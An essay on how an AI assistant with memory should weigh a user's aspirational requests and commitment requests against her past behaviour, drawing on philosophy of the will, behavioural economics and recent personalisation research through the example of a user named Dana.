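# When a user's aspirations contradict their past behaviour: which should an AI assistant serve?

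## What is the conflict between a request and a record?

An AI assistant that remembers its user has two sources of information about what that person wants, their requests and their past behaviour. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the assistant has to act on one of them or on some mixture of both.

Suppose a user called Dana asks the assistant on her tablet to make her a reader of long books. Over the last 30 evenings, the assistant has logged her reading on 4 and watching short videos on the other 26. Tonight she is free again. The assistant could offer her a novel or a queue of videos, and it has some evidence for each choice.

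Dana has made an aspirational request, which asks for help in becoming a kind of person, or living in a way, that the user's past behaviour does not match. The 30 evenings are part of her behavioural record, which covers whatever a system has stored or can infer about her past choices, such as clicks, purchases, chats and use of time. Economists have older terms for the two sides of this gap. A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference, an idea associated with the economist Paul Samuelson, is what an observer infers they want from what they chose. Revealed preference is appealing because saying you want something takes little effort, while Dana spent 26 evenings on her videos. But the inference only works if she was choosing what she wanted on the whole, and her request is a reason to doubt that she was.

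A second request is harder. Dana tells the assistant "do not let me order alcohol, whatever I tell you later", and on a Friday night two weeks later she tells it to order wine. The first instruction is a commitment request, which asks the assistant to hold the user to a plan even if she later asks it not to. In the book example, Dana's request conflicted with her behaviour, but here two of her instructions conflict and the assistant cannot obey both. A mistake is also more serious, because blocking the order overrides what an adult is asking for now, whereas Dana can ignore a novel she does not feel like reading.

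One common explanation for both cases is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate discomforts and pleasures, which leads them to reverse their plans. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe how people usually plan to wait for the better option while both are distant, then switch to the immediate reward as the choice gets close. At noon Dana would pick the novel for the evening, but at nine she opens the videos, although neither has changed. If that is what happened on the 26 evenings, her record is one-sided, because the assistant logs what she does at nine and never what she would have chosen at noon. But a hard month at work may have worn her out, or she may like the thought of being a reader more than she likes reading, and a count of evenings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

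Kanwal and Tran also sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The identity layer includes second-order desires, meaning desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. If they are right, Dana's request and her record may accurately reflect two different preferences.

### Evidence about ends and evidence about means

An assistant can use a record in two ways that are easily confused. It can treat the 26 evenings as evidence about ends and conclude that Dana prefers videos, whatever she says. Or it can treat them as evidence about means, taking the goal from her request and looking for what is likely to work. Suppose she started before eight on the 4 evenings she read, and sat down after nine on the others. The record is a reason to stop offering books if it is evidence about ends, but a reason to offer them earlier if it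 is evidence about means.

Kanwal and Tran cite research on goal systems in which people often kept a goal while changing the actions they used to reach it. This gives some support to distinguishing people's goals from their actions, since it suggests that a failed action is weak evidence that someone has dropped the goal.

Two studies of how people use AI tools suggest consulting the record about means in particular. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people wanted AI to draft emails that took effort to write, but believed that urgency drove their decision. An assistant designed around their own account would have offered help with the wrong emails. Their choices were also hard to predict from the emails' attributes, and statistical models trained on those attributes were only about 60% accurate. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*,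 Chen and Zheng (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with the ratings they gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models. The ratings were associated with features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, at least as strongly as with text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about.

In Chen and Zheng's data, people who said they prioritised a quality still favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Their stated priorities were therefore a fair guide to the general quality they wanted, but a poor guide to the concrete features that would please them. This fits an arrangement where the assistant takes the goal from the user's request and the details from their record. The evidence is only suggestive for Dana, because rating a chatbot's answer takes seconds and involves little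 temptation, and neither study was about breaking a habit.

Enough evidence about means can also become evidence about ends. If the assistant had offered earlier hours, shorter chapters and audiobooks, and Dana had turned them all down for a year, it would be more plausible that she does not much want to read. Her 30 evenings are much weaker evidence of that, because they all came before the assistant had tried anything.

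### Four simple policies

An assistant could settle such conflicts with a fixed policy. Four are simple enough to state in a few words.

| Policy | On Dana's next free evening | When she asks for wine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the request | Opens the novel at her page and holds back video suggestions | Refuses if the earlier request counts, orders if the latest one does |
| Follow the record | Queues short videos | Orders it, if she has usually ordered wine on Fridays |
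| Blend the two | Offers a chapter, then videos | Orders a smaller amount, or orders after a delay |
| Ask | Asks which she would like | Asks whether the earlier instruction still stands |

Three of the four have counterparts in research on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind current assistants. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a model decides whether to ignore a user's stored preferences, support the current task while partly keeping them, or let them dominate. The benchmark does not include asking the user as an option.

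An assistant can follow Dana's request without a theory of Dana's psychology. But if it follows the request literally, it ignores what could be learned from the record about how to achieve the goal, and offers the same novel at the same bad hour every night. In the wine case there are two requests, so someone must first decide which to follow.

An assistant that follows the record does roughly what a video feed does. But aspirational requests by definition do not match the record, so a policy of discounting mismatched requests would discount all of them, and most heavily where the person has furthest to go. The policy also tends to create evidence that supports it. If the assistant queues videos and Dana watches them, the tally becomes 27 evenings out of 31.

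A similar but more attractive policy is for the assistant to avoid surprising people. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) discuss a 2024 definition by Gabriel and colleagues on which an assistant acts in line with the user's expectations. Schiller and colleagues take this to mean that users should recognise the assistant's actions as something they would or could have done themselves. The difference between "would" and "could" matters for Dana, who probably would have watched videos but certainly could have read. Gabriel and colleagues also let an assistant suggest new behaviour if it asks permission, and Dana's request arguably gives that permission in advance.

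Blending sounds moderate, but a little arithmetic shows that it often is not. Let the assistant score each activity, with weight *w* on the request and 1 − *w* on the record. The request gives the novel 1 and the videos 0; the record gives them 4/30 and 26/30. The totals are then:

- novel: *w* + (1 − *w*) × 4/30
- videos: (1 − *w*) × 26/30

The novel scores higher whenever *w* is above 22/52, or about 0.42. An assistant that picks the higher score will therefore offer the novel every night or the videos every night, depending on the value of *w* that a developer chose. A compromise would require splitting the evening, and half an hour of videos may be what stops Dana from opening the book. Blending works better when the history fills a gap in the request. For example, *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores agents on carrying out a request while meeting constraints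 inferred from the user's history, such as a liking for spicy food. That history can help when someone asks for a dinner booking without naming a cuisine, but Dana has already said that she wants to read.

Asking the user is often safe, but if present bias is at work, the answer depends on when the assistant asks. Dana feels the pull of the videos most strongly at nine in the evening, and she might well give the opposite answer on Sunday morning. An assistant that asks is therefore still choosing between her conflicting preferences through its timing. In the wine example, asking her when she orders comes close to ignoring her commitment request, since she told the assistant that her later words should not count.

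### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, few products had to choose between a user's request and the record of their behaviour. Early chatbots kept little beyond the current conversation, so they had only the request to go on. Video feeds tracked what users watched but gave them few ways to say what they hoped to become. Personal agents have both kinds of information and can also act on the user's behalf.

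Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a personal agent that turns long-term goals into action plans, remembers details a person mentioned only once, makes suggestions unprompted and works across the person's apps. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI sells a rival called Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, depending on the accounts a user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2 December 2026) reports that OpenAI has extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. OpenAI's tests of agent performance include ordering groceries, a task to which Dana's instruction about alcohol would apply.

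Some of Meta's safeguards also affect that instruction. Muse checks with the user before a purchase, and users can tell it to "forget" particular things it has learned. These are sensible protections against an agent that oversteps, but they also let what the user wants at the moment override what she asked for earlier. On Friday night, Dana could approve the wine or have the agent forget what she said two weeks ago. It is hard to see where a commitment request would fit among such controls.

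The way an assistant stores memories can also affect whether it favours a user's goals or her past behaviour. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which presents a benchmark for long-term memory, separates memories of users' preferences, activities and long-term goals. The activity entries change most often, while goals change little once a user has introduced them. In such a system Dana would have one old entry about becoming a reader and many recent ones about videos, all accurate. An assistant that gave more weight to recent or frequent entries would favour the videos, even though nobody had decided that they matter more to her.

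### What researchers have left open

Surveys of personalised language models published in 2026 describe this conflict without resolving it. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour. They note that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, so developers frequently turn to implicit ones. This tilts systems towards the record because it contains more data, as in Dana's case, where she made her request once but adds to her record every evening.

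The survey's formal definition leaves the same gap. A personalised agent selects an action *a* according to a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *s* is the state of the environment, *h* is the agent's internal state and *p* represents the user's preferences, drawn from interaction history, feedback or explicit input. Dana's request and her 26 evenings both feed into the single variable *p*, and the definition does not specify how to combine them when they disagree. Xu and colleagues want assistants to learn a user's stable routines while staying responsive to changing goals, and they list telling transient preferences from durable ones as an open problem. In Dana's case, either the videos or the wish to read may be the transient preference.

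*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 541 cases in which a user's stored memories conflict and no single answer is right. In 121 of them the user keeps adopting, abandoning and retrying a habit, and in 227 the sources disagree, as when a self-report contradicts an inference from behaviour. Even when given all the relevant memories, the models recognised conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their recommendations or asked a well-aimed question. Fixed rules for resolving the conflicts proved insufficient, and the paper proposes choosing an action case by case, with options that include asking, deferring and running a reversible trial. For Dana, a trial might be a week of novels before eight o'clock. These findings count against adopting any of the four policies for every case, but the cases are synthetic and the scores measure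 response quality, so they cannot show which approach leaves people better off.

Other work starts from the same difficulty, including *Beyond Preference Following* (2026), a benchmark of clashes between stored writing preferences and current requests. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine someone learning a new subject who keeps requesting direct answers. A model personalised to that behaviour would comply, while a model aimed at learning might offer hints. They ask "which preferences should dominate when conflict arises" and how systems should treat patterns that users show but might not endorse on reflection, but leave both questions open. This case is hard to settle by trusting what people say over what they do, because the learner's past behaviour consists of requests, as does the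 original wish to learn. To choose between them, an assistant needs some view of which one represents what the person wants.

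## Does the wish or the behaviour speak for the person?

At nine in the evening, Dana has one free hour and wants both to read and to watch videos. She has both desires at the same moment, so we can set aside the problem of plans that an earlier self makes for a later one. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether one of two conflicting desires can belong to a person in a way that the other does not. If it can, an assistant should presumably serve that desire, provided it can tell which one it is.

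### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He distinguishes first-order desires to do something from second-order desires about one's own desires. He uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. On most evenings, Dana's will is the desire to watch videos, even if she also wants to read.

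Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for a drug in order to understand them better, but has no wish to take it. Someone with a second-order volition wants a particular desire to move her to act, so she must already have that desire. If Dana wants her desire to read to determine what she does on weekday evenings, she already wants to read. If she would merely like to be the sort of person who feels drawn to long books, she may be like the doctor, and reading a novel at nine o'clock would not satisfy any desire she has now.

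Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third addict does not care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, his term for a creature with no second-order volitions. Because the unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

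A log of drug use would look the same for all three men. If Frankfurt is right about what separates them, counting the evenings Dana spends watching videos cannot show whether she watches willingly, and her request is better evidence. An assistant built on his account would follow the request whenever it expressed a second-order volition, no matter how often her past behaviour contradicted it.

The account gives no guidance when second-order desires conflict. Dana might want to be a reader and also want to be someone who can relax in the evening without feeling guilty. Frankfurt thinks a person who cannot resolve such a conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition, which would leave the assistant with nothing to follow. He also sets no standard for how people form these volitions, and notes that they can do so capriciously and without serious thought. So a wish Dana picked up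 from an advertisement ten minutes ago could qualify as easily as one she has had for years.

### From wanting to valuing

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) doubted that a desire could gain authority just by being about another desire. He points out that second-order desires are still desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Dana wants to read, wants to watch, and wants the desire to read to win. If someone asks why that last desire speaks for her, she could cite a third-order desire in its favour, but the same question would arise about that one, and so on without end.

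Frankfurt had foreseen this regress. He held that a person can stop it by identifying decisively with a desire. A man who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work, for example, doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want this. Watson found the reply arbitrary. If decisive commitment gives a desire its authority, there is no need to rank desires into orders, and a person could just as well commit herself directly to a course of action. He thought people usually do this. Someone deciding how to spend an evening normally asks what is worth doing, without first examining her desires.

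Watson's alternative separates valuing from wanting. To value something is to judge it good or worthwhile, and this judgement brings some motivation with it. Appetites and passions can motivate people regardless of what they judge good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees no value in this act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person sees some good in both options but more strongly wants the one she values less, which is probably Dana's situation.

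Watson contrasts a view he finds in Hume, that reason only works out how to satisfy the desires a person happens to have, with Plato's view that reason also determines what is worth wanting. An assistant that infers Dana's goals from her clicks and then computes the best way to serve them treats her as Hume's kind of agent. On Watson's view, it leaves out her judgement, the part of her that ranks the goals.

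On this account, Dana's values are the aims and principles she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Watson warns that a desire can influence someone's judgement while it lasts. An assistant could allow for this by asking Dana on a Sunday morning whether videos are a good way to spend a tired Wednesday evening. If she says yes when no video is tempting her, the 26 evenings reflect something she values. People can value indulging an appetite, as they do when they look forward to dinner. If she says yes only at nine at night, the assistant has reason to discount the answer.

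Watson does not always count a professed ideal as one of the person's values. A habitual aversion to divorce can persist in someone who sees no justification for staying married, and he thinks this aversion is no more one of her values than hunger is. Dana's request might be similar if she grew up among people who looked down on television. Behaviour also matters, because if an alleged value never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, that would disconfirm the claim that she held it. Dana's four evenings of reading are enough to pass this test, whereas a user who had ignored novels through two years of free evenings might fail it. For cases in between, Watson says only that values must have a considerable influence on motivation, which a developer cannot turn into a threshold.

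Neither account deals well with where an ideal came from. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he admits that his own theory faces the same difficulty. If an assistant praised readers to Dana for months, it could lead her to make a request that both accounts would treat as her own.

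### When behaviour is wiser than principle

Frankfurt and Watson both treat what a person endorses or judges best as decisive. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks considered judgement has no special authority. Her best-known example, which she developed with Timothy Schroeder, comes from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has been helping Jim escape from slavery but believes he ought to turn him in. When he gets the chance, he cannot do it, and he sends the searchers away by pretending that the man on the raft is his father and has smallpox.

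Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own best judgement. *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (Llobera, 2017) quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's definition of inverse akrasia, in which the akratic act is better than the one the person's judgement recommended. Suppose Huck Finn had asked an AI assistant to help him become a boy who does his duty. The assistant would have helped return Jim to slavery if it had followed Huck's request, and helped Jim escape if it had followed Huck's behaviour.

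Another of Arpaly's characters, Emily, is closer to Dana. She is a doctoral student in chemistry who has always judged that she should finish her degree. She grows restless and loses interest, for good reasons given what she cares about, and she leaves. *acting rationally* (2019) summarises the case as one in which Emily quits rationally although she never deliberated about quitting. Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue*, in a passage that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) discusses, that following one's best judgement can be seriously irrational where acting against it would be only trivially so. Dana's reluctance might be like Emily's. Perhaps the novels she chose are dull, or she needs rest more than literature, and she has responded to this without putting it into words.

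A professed ideal can also be unreliable for more ordinary reasons. The person may have taken it from other people, as in the divorce example. She may be deceiving herself, which Frankfurt thinks is as possible with second-order desires as with any others. Stating an ideal also takes little effort, and saying that she wanted to become a reader may even have given Dana some of the satisfaction of being one.

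Still, Arpaly's examples persuade because the reader can see the good reason behind what the character does. Jim is a human being and Huck's friend, and chemistry is making Emily miserable. Most smoking against one's better judgement is not inverse akrasia. Philosophers also disagree about Huck, whom Jonathan Bennett saw as torn between morality and sympathy. Some have used such cases to argue that conduct reveals a person's true values whether or not she endorses them. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* criticises these views and concludes that defenders of the wider approach behind them should stop talking about real selves altogether.

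An assistant can learn from Arpaly to look for reasons that a user's behaviour might reflect. If Dana watches videos because she is exhausted, she has a reason, and the assistant might offer an easier book or leave her alone. If she watches because the next one starts automatically, her behaviour reflects no judgement about books. But the assistant often cannot tell which explanation is right. To say that the videos were the wiser choice, it would also need its own view of what is good for her, and her request and her record give conflicting evidence about that.

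### Wanting a value one does not yet have

The accounts so far assume that Dana already has the values, whether she finds them by reflection or shows them in what she does. *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), is about people trying to acquire a value that they only partly grasp. A review of the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, also titled *Aspiration*, describes a student, Gina, who is considering a course in music appreciation. Gina does not much value classical music, but she has had glimpses of its value and is dissatisfied with her indifference.

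Gina cannot fully state her reason for taking the course, because she would already have to appreciate the music to do so. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. Part of a proleptic reason appeals to the person as she is now, and she will fully understand the other part only once she has changed. Dana, for example, might open a novel tonight because her sister loved it, while also hoping to find something in it that she cannot yet describe.

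Callard groups Frankfurt and Watson as theorists of self-endorsement and argues that endorsement cannot produce new values. Suppose someone holds exactly three values. If she asks whether the first is worth holding, she uses that same value to judge, which biases the answer. She could ask whether a person with only the other two should hold it, but she is not that person, so the answer has no bearing on what she should value. Or she could ask what would best fit her values as a whole and conclude that she ought to value literature, but she would still not value it.

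A dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson makes the problem more general. If a person's new value follows from the values she already has, she is only working out the implications of who she was. If it does not, she did not bring it about herself. Callard's solution is to judge an aspirant's present desires by the standard of her later self, who does not exist yet. Her paper *Proleptic Reasons* concludes that nobody could derive an aspirant's reasons for pursuing a new value by rationally extrapolating from her current desires. That is awkward for an assistant that infers goals by such extrapolation, whether it starts from clicks or from a questionnaire.

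Many requests for self-improvement do not involve aspiration in this sense. Callard's example is a person who joins a gym because she already values her health and expects to come to like exercise. If Dana wants to read because it would help her sleep, she is like the gym-goer, and the assistant may suggest something that works better than novels. But if she wants to discover what other people find in long books, better sleep would not give her that.

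An aspirant can look just like a weak-willed person, since both say one thing and do another. The weak-willed person, as usually described, firmly judges that reading is better but fails to act on that judgement. An aspirant's judgement is less settled because she does not yet see the value of reading clearly, and she sometimes still looks at her evening as someone who would rather watch videos. Callard describes her as torn between two evaluative perspectives, and says she neither identifies with the one she is trying to acquire nor is alienated from it. The two probably need different help. Hiding the videos might be enough for a weak-willed Dana. If she is an aspirant, she would still not know what is good about the novel, and she might gain more from a shorter book or a conversation about the chapter where she gave up.

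We should therefore expect a real aspirant's past behaviour to contradict the aspiration, at least early on. Someone whose behaviour already matched it would have little left to aspire to. Callard sees the work of aspiration in people's struggles to stay interested and in their repeated attempts to get something right before they know what that would involve. In *Aspiration*, another review of the book, Thomason writes that the process can include "fits and starts".

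Some invented numbers illustrate how little the mismatch proves. Suppose half of the people who ask to become readers are real aspirants and half have only a passing wish, and that 90% of the aspirants and 95% of the others spent most of the previous month's evenings on something else. An assistant that sees such a month in Dana's record should put the chance that she is an aspirant at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%, barely below the initial 50%. Now suppose that, among people with such a month, 70% of the aspirants and 20% of the others tried to read several times. Dana tried on 4 evenings, which would raise the chance to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.19), or about 77%. The real percentages are unknown, but the few attempts in a record like hers may be more informative than the many evenings without one.

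Callard treats aspiration as a kind of work, so a user who makes the request but never tries anything is not aspiring, however often she repeats it. Callard accepts that parents, teachers and lovers can transform people's values, but thinks they assist a person's own efforts rather than replace them. By that standard, an assistant may choose a first book for Dana or talk to her about it, but if it summarises every novel so that she need not read them, it replaces the reading that was supposed to change her.

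Callard's account is least helpful on how the assistant could know what the future Dana values. The assistant cannot ask her, and the present Dana has only a partial sense of those values. An assistant that claimed to know them better than she does could justify putting a lot of pressure on her in the name of her future self. It would also have to tell lapses from real changes of value, a difficulty that *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) raises for AI advisers.

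### The same dispute in economics

Economists usually assume that people's choices show what is good for them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, separate revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when people choose passively or have little experience, when the decision is complex, when a third party is marketing something, and when benefits and drawbacks arrive at different times. Several of these conditions apply to Dana. The feed may start the next video automatically, its owner profits from her attention, and she has read few long novels.

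The effect of passive choice can be very large. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how new employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled everyone who did not object, 86% to 96% were. The employees' interest in saving for retirement is unlikely to have changed that much.

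For choices over time, Beshears and colleagues give a numerical example of present bias. A task costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and the person counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. The task is then worth:

- in advance: −(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1
- at the moment of action: −4 + (½ × 6) = −1

She has revealed two opposite preferences, so her choices alone cannot show which of them represents her interests.

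The paper proposes six methods for getting closer to normative preferences, none of them sufficient alone. One person's assistant can't use some of them, such as averaging many people's choices so that their errors cancel out. But it could turn off automatic play and make Dana choose each evening with no default. It could also give more weight to what she chooses after finishing two or three books, because experienced choosers make fewer mistakes. Beshears and colleagues cite credit card data in which new account holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees were mostly mistakes.

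The paper also gives self-reports some weight. Economists have traditionally dismissed them because saying something doesn't commit a person to doing it, and Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take them at face value. But they note that people can also act to impress others, and that it would be strange to infer someone's preferences without at least considering her own view. They cite a survey in which 70% of US smokers said they wanted to quit. About 41% had stopped for at least a day during the previous year in an unsuccessful attempt to quit, so many had acted on the wish.

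Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments advise people only when the different measures tend to agree, leave them free to ignore the advice, and withdraw when the measures conflict. Taken literally, this would have the assistant withdraw from Dana's case, since her words and her choices conflict. But Dana asked for advice, unlike many of the people governments advise. Doctors, whom Beshears and colleagues also mention, are a better model for an assistant because they have only the authority that patients delegate to them. Withdrawing would also not be neutral if the tablet keeps queuing videos.

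### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people always have consistent preferences beneath their errors. They argue that much of behavioural economics aims to "purify" people's preferences by removing the effects of error. This approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and the economists who use it never explain how the inner agent comes to have consistent preferences. In one of their examples, workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones, such as Mars bars, in the late afternoon than after lunch. The time of day is a poor reason for choosing one snack over another, but that does not show whether choosing the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

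Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever the staff have displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that these facts must settle which is better, all things considered. If the facts don't settle it, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking the more prominent item, as Joe does. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then not reveal a hidden preference for cake or fruit.

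The same could be true of Dana. An assistant that corrected for her tiredness, autoplay and the position of the icons on her screen might find that she had no preference left between novels and videos. If Infante and colleagues are right, the assistant should at least stop claiming to know what she really wants, but it can't use their argument to decide what to show her at nine o'clock.

Thoma (2020) calls a later version of the argument, in a book by Sugden, a powerful critique. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. One of them, structural rationality, concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, and the paper argues that it needs no inner agent. The dispute has also narrowed a little. Infante and colleagues had treated the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a defender of purification, but their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*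 (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse it.

The critique may also be weaker in Dana's case. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing systems, one far-sighted and one impulsive, is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more sceptical about applying it to everyday inconsistencies. Dana is more like that drug user than like Joe, because she has asked for help and has sat down with a book on 4 evenings, while Joe has no complaint about his lunch.

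An assistant can act on Dana's request because she is entitled to decide how she spends her evenings. This reason for helping her is simpler than any of the accounts of the self, and it holds even if Infante and colleagues are right. But it also applies to the request she makes on Friday night, when she tells the assistant to order wine.

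## May an earlier self bind a later one?

Dana's right to run her own life supports both of her instructions about alcohol, so the assistant cannot use it to decide which one to follow on Friday night. The best-known philosophical example of this problem concerns a promise between a husband and wife, where the two requests are years apart instead of weeks.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he says, "I want you to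 think that I cease to exist". By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

The case for refusing the husband depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit thinks what matters is the psychological connections between different parts of a life, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections can be strong or weak, so survival is a matter of degree. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier self and a later self. On this view, the wife made her promise to the young man, and her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it. She is like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

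The case for listening to the husband starts from a rule that Parfit says most people accept: anyone of sound mind who has received a promise can always release the person who made it. The husband seems to be of sound mind, since he has simply stopped believing in socialism. Bagchi argues in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that revising our values is a valuable part of being a moral agent, and that long-term obligations serve our older values at the expense of our updated ones. Matsumura says in *Binding Future Selves* that courts considering certain agreements between intimates have reasoned that the later self deserves protection from the earlier self's choices.

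Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds a problem in Parfit's own account. Nobody can bind another person by a promise, so if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too over 20 years, which would weaken her own commitment. The husband also still has many of his old memories, traits and projects. Since she made her promise to the whole young man and not only to the socialist in him, he keeps some power to release her. These objections are hard to answer, and they make her refusal seem much less justified than Parfit suggests.

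Parfit's story gives even less support to Dana's earlier instruction. Her memories, character and plans are almost unchanged after two weeks, so the assistant has no earlier, different self to be loyal to. But Parfit also mentions a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Parfit accepts that begging does not simply release the friend, and he explains this by saying that addiction clouds judgement, without appealing to separate selves. If Dana's earlier instruction outranks her later one, it must be for a similar reason, that her judgement is worse on Friday than it was two weeks before.

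### Which side should an outsider take?

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people sometimes act as if two selves took turns in command. He distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who knows she will want to watch a late film normally books a room with a television. If she asks for a room without one because she knows she will want to watch, she is trying to stop her later self from doing what it wants. Her two selves can't easily bargain because they are never present at the same time, so each has to outmanoeuvre the other.

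A person who wants to bind her later self may also ask other people to help, and then they have to choose which self to side with. Schelling thought most everyday cases seem easy. People drag a friend out of bed if he would otherwise be late for work, and they feel guilty if they hand car keys to a drunk. Schelling noticed that helpers usually feel obliged to the sober self who asked for help and to whom they will have to explain themselves the next day.

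Schelling was less sure after thinking about a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and he begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith cauterise the stump with a hot iron. They hold him down, and afterwards he shows no resentment. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right, since in Ahab's place he would thank them. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would no longer be facing the iron when he gave them. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, and was merely siding with the Ahab who wanted to live. An assistant that relies on Dana's gratitude on Saturday morning has the same difficulty, because by then she no longer wants the wine.

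Typically one self plans ahead to restrain the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode. Schelling reports that the social theorist Jon Elster proposed this asymmetry as a possible basis for deciding which self is authentic. By this test, Dana's earlier self would be the authentic one, because she made a plan about Friday, and on Friday she is only trying to get some wine. But the planner is not always the self to help. Schelling's list of hard cases includes girls with anorexia, and a user with that illness might carefully instruct an assistant never to let her order dinner. Schelling also warns that the "wrong" self could act first and bind the other, for example by making sure there is always liquor in the office.

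In the hardest cases, he thought, looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because both selves can be authentic. The outsider then has to deal fairly with two people who want opposite things. This is a question of distribution, and examining either self more closely won't answer it.

### Ulysses and the mast

The usual model for such arrangements is Homer's story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship has passed. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

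*Ulysses and the Sirens* (Elster, 1979) treats self-binding as a way for people who know they are weak to act rationally. A person must set up a causal process in the outside world that makes the intended later choice more likely, as the ropes did for Ulysses; a firm resolution is not enough. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned whether giving one's car keys to a friend before drinking counts, because the friend has to decide at midnight whether to return them, perhaps when the drinker's child has fallen ill and needs a doctor. Dana's assistant is more like the friend than the ropes. It can make an exception if she wants wine for a stew, but she can also argue with it, which she could not do with a locked cupboard.

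In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to a second book on self-binding, Elster does not reject the idea, but he says he changed his mind about constitutions, which he had described as a society's way of binding itself. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth, and noted that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. The same doubt would apply to an assistant shared by a household. If Dana's husband set the rule about alcohol, or pressed her to set it, the assistant would be enforcing his will on her. Schelling thought the most persuasive objection to legally enforceable vows was that employers, judges and spouses could all demand them.

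### Choosing for someone you have not yet become

Self-binding also assumes that the earlier self knows enough to decide for the later one. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, argues that for some decisions nobody can know enough. Her main example is having a first child. She thinks people cannot know what this will be like for them until they do it, and that it may also change what they care about most. They can't find out how much they will value the result by imagining it or by asking parents, who can only report how they themselves changed.

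Suppose an ambitious lawyer who is expecting a baby tells her AI assistant to stop her from moving to a less demanding job, whatever she says after the birth. She may be right that she'll be exhausted and tempted to give up too soon. But she is also making a rule for a later self whose values she can't predict well. If she asks a year later for help leaving the firm, she can raise much the same objection as a patient in one of Schelling's examples, who protests that the self who gave the order "couldn't know what I know now".

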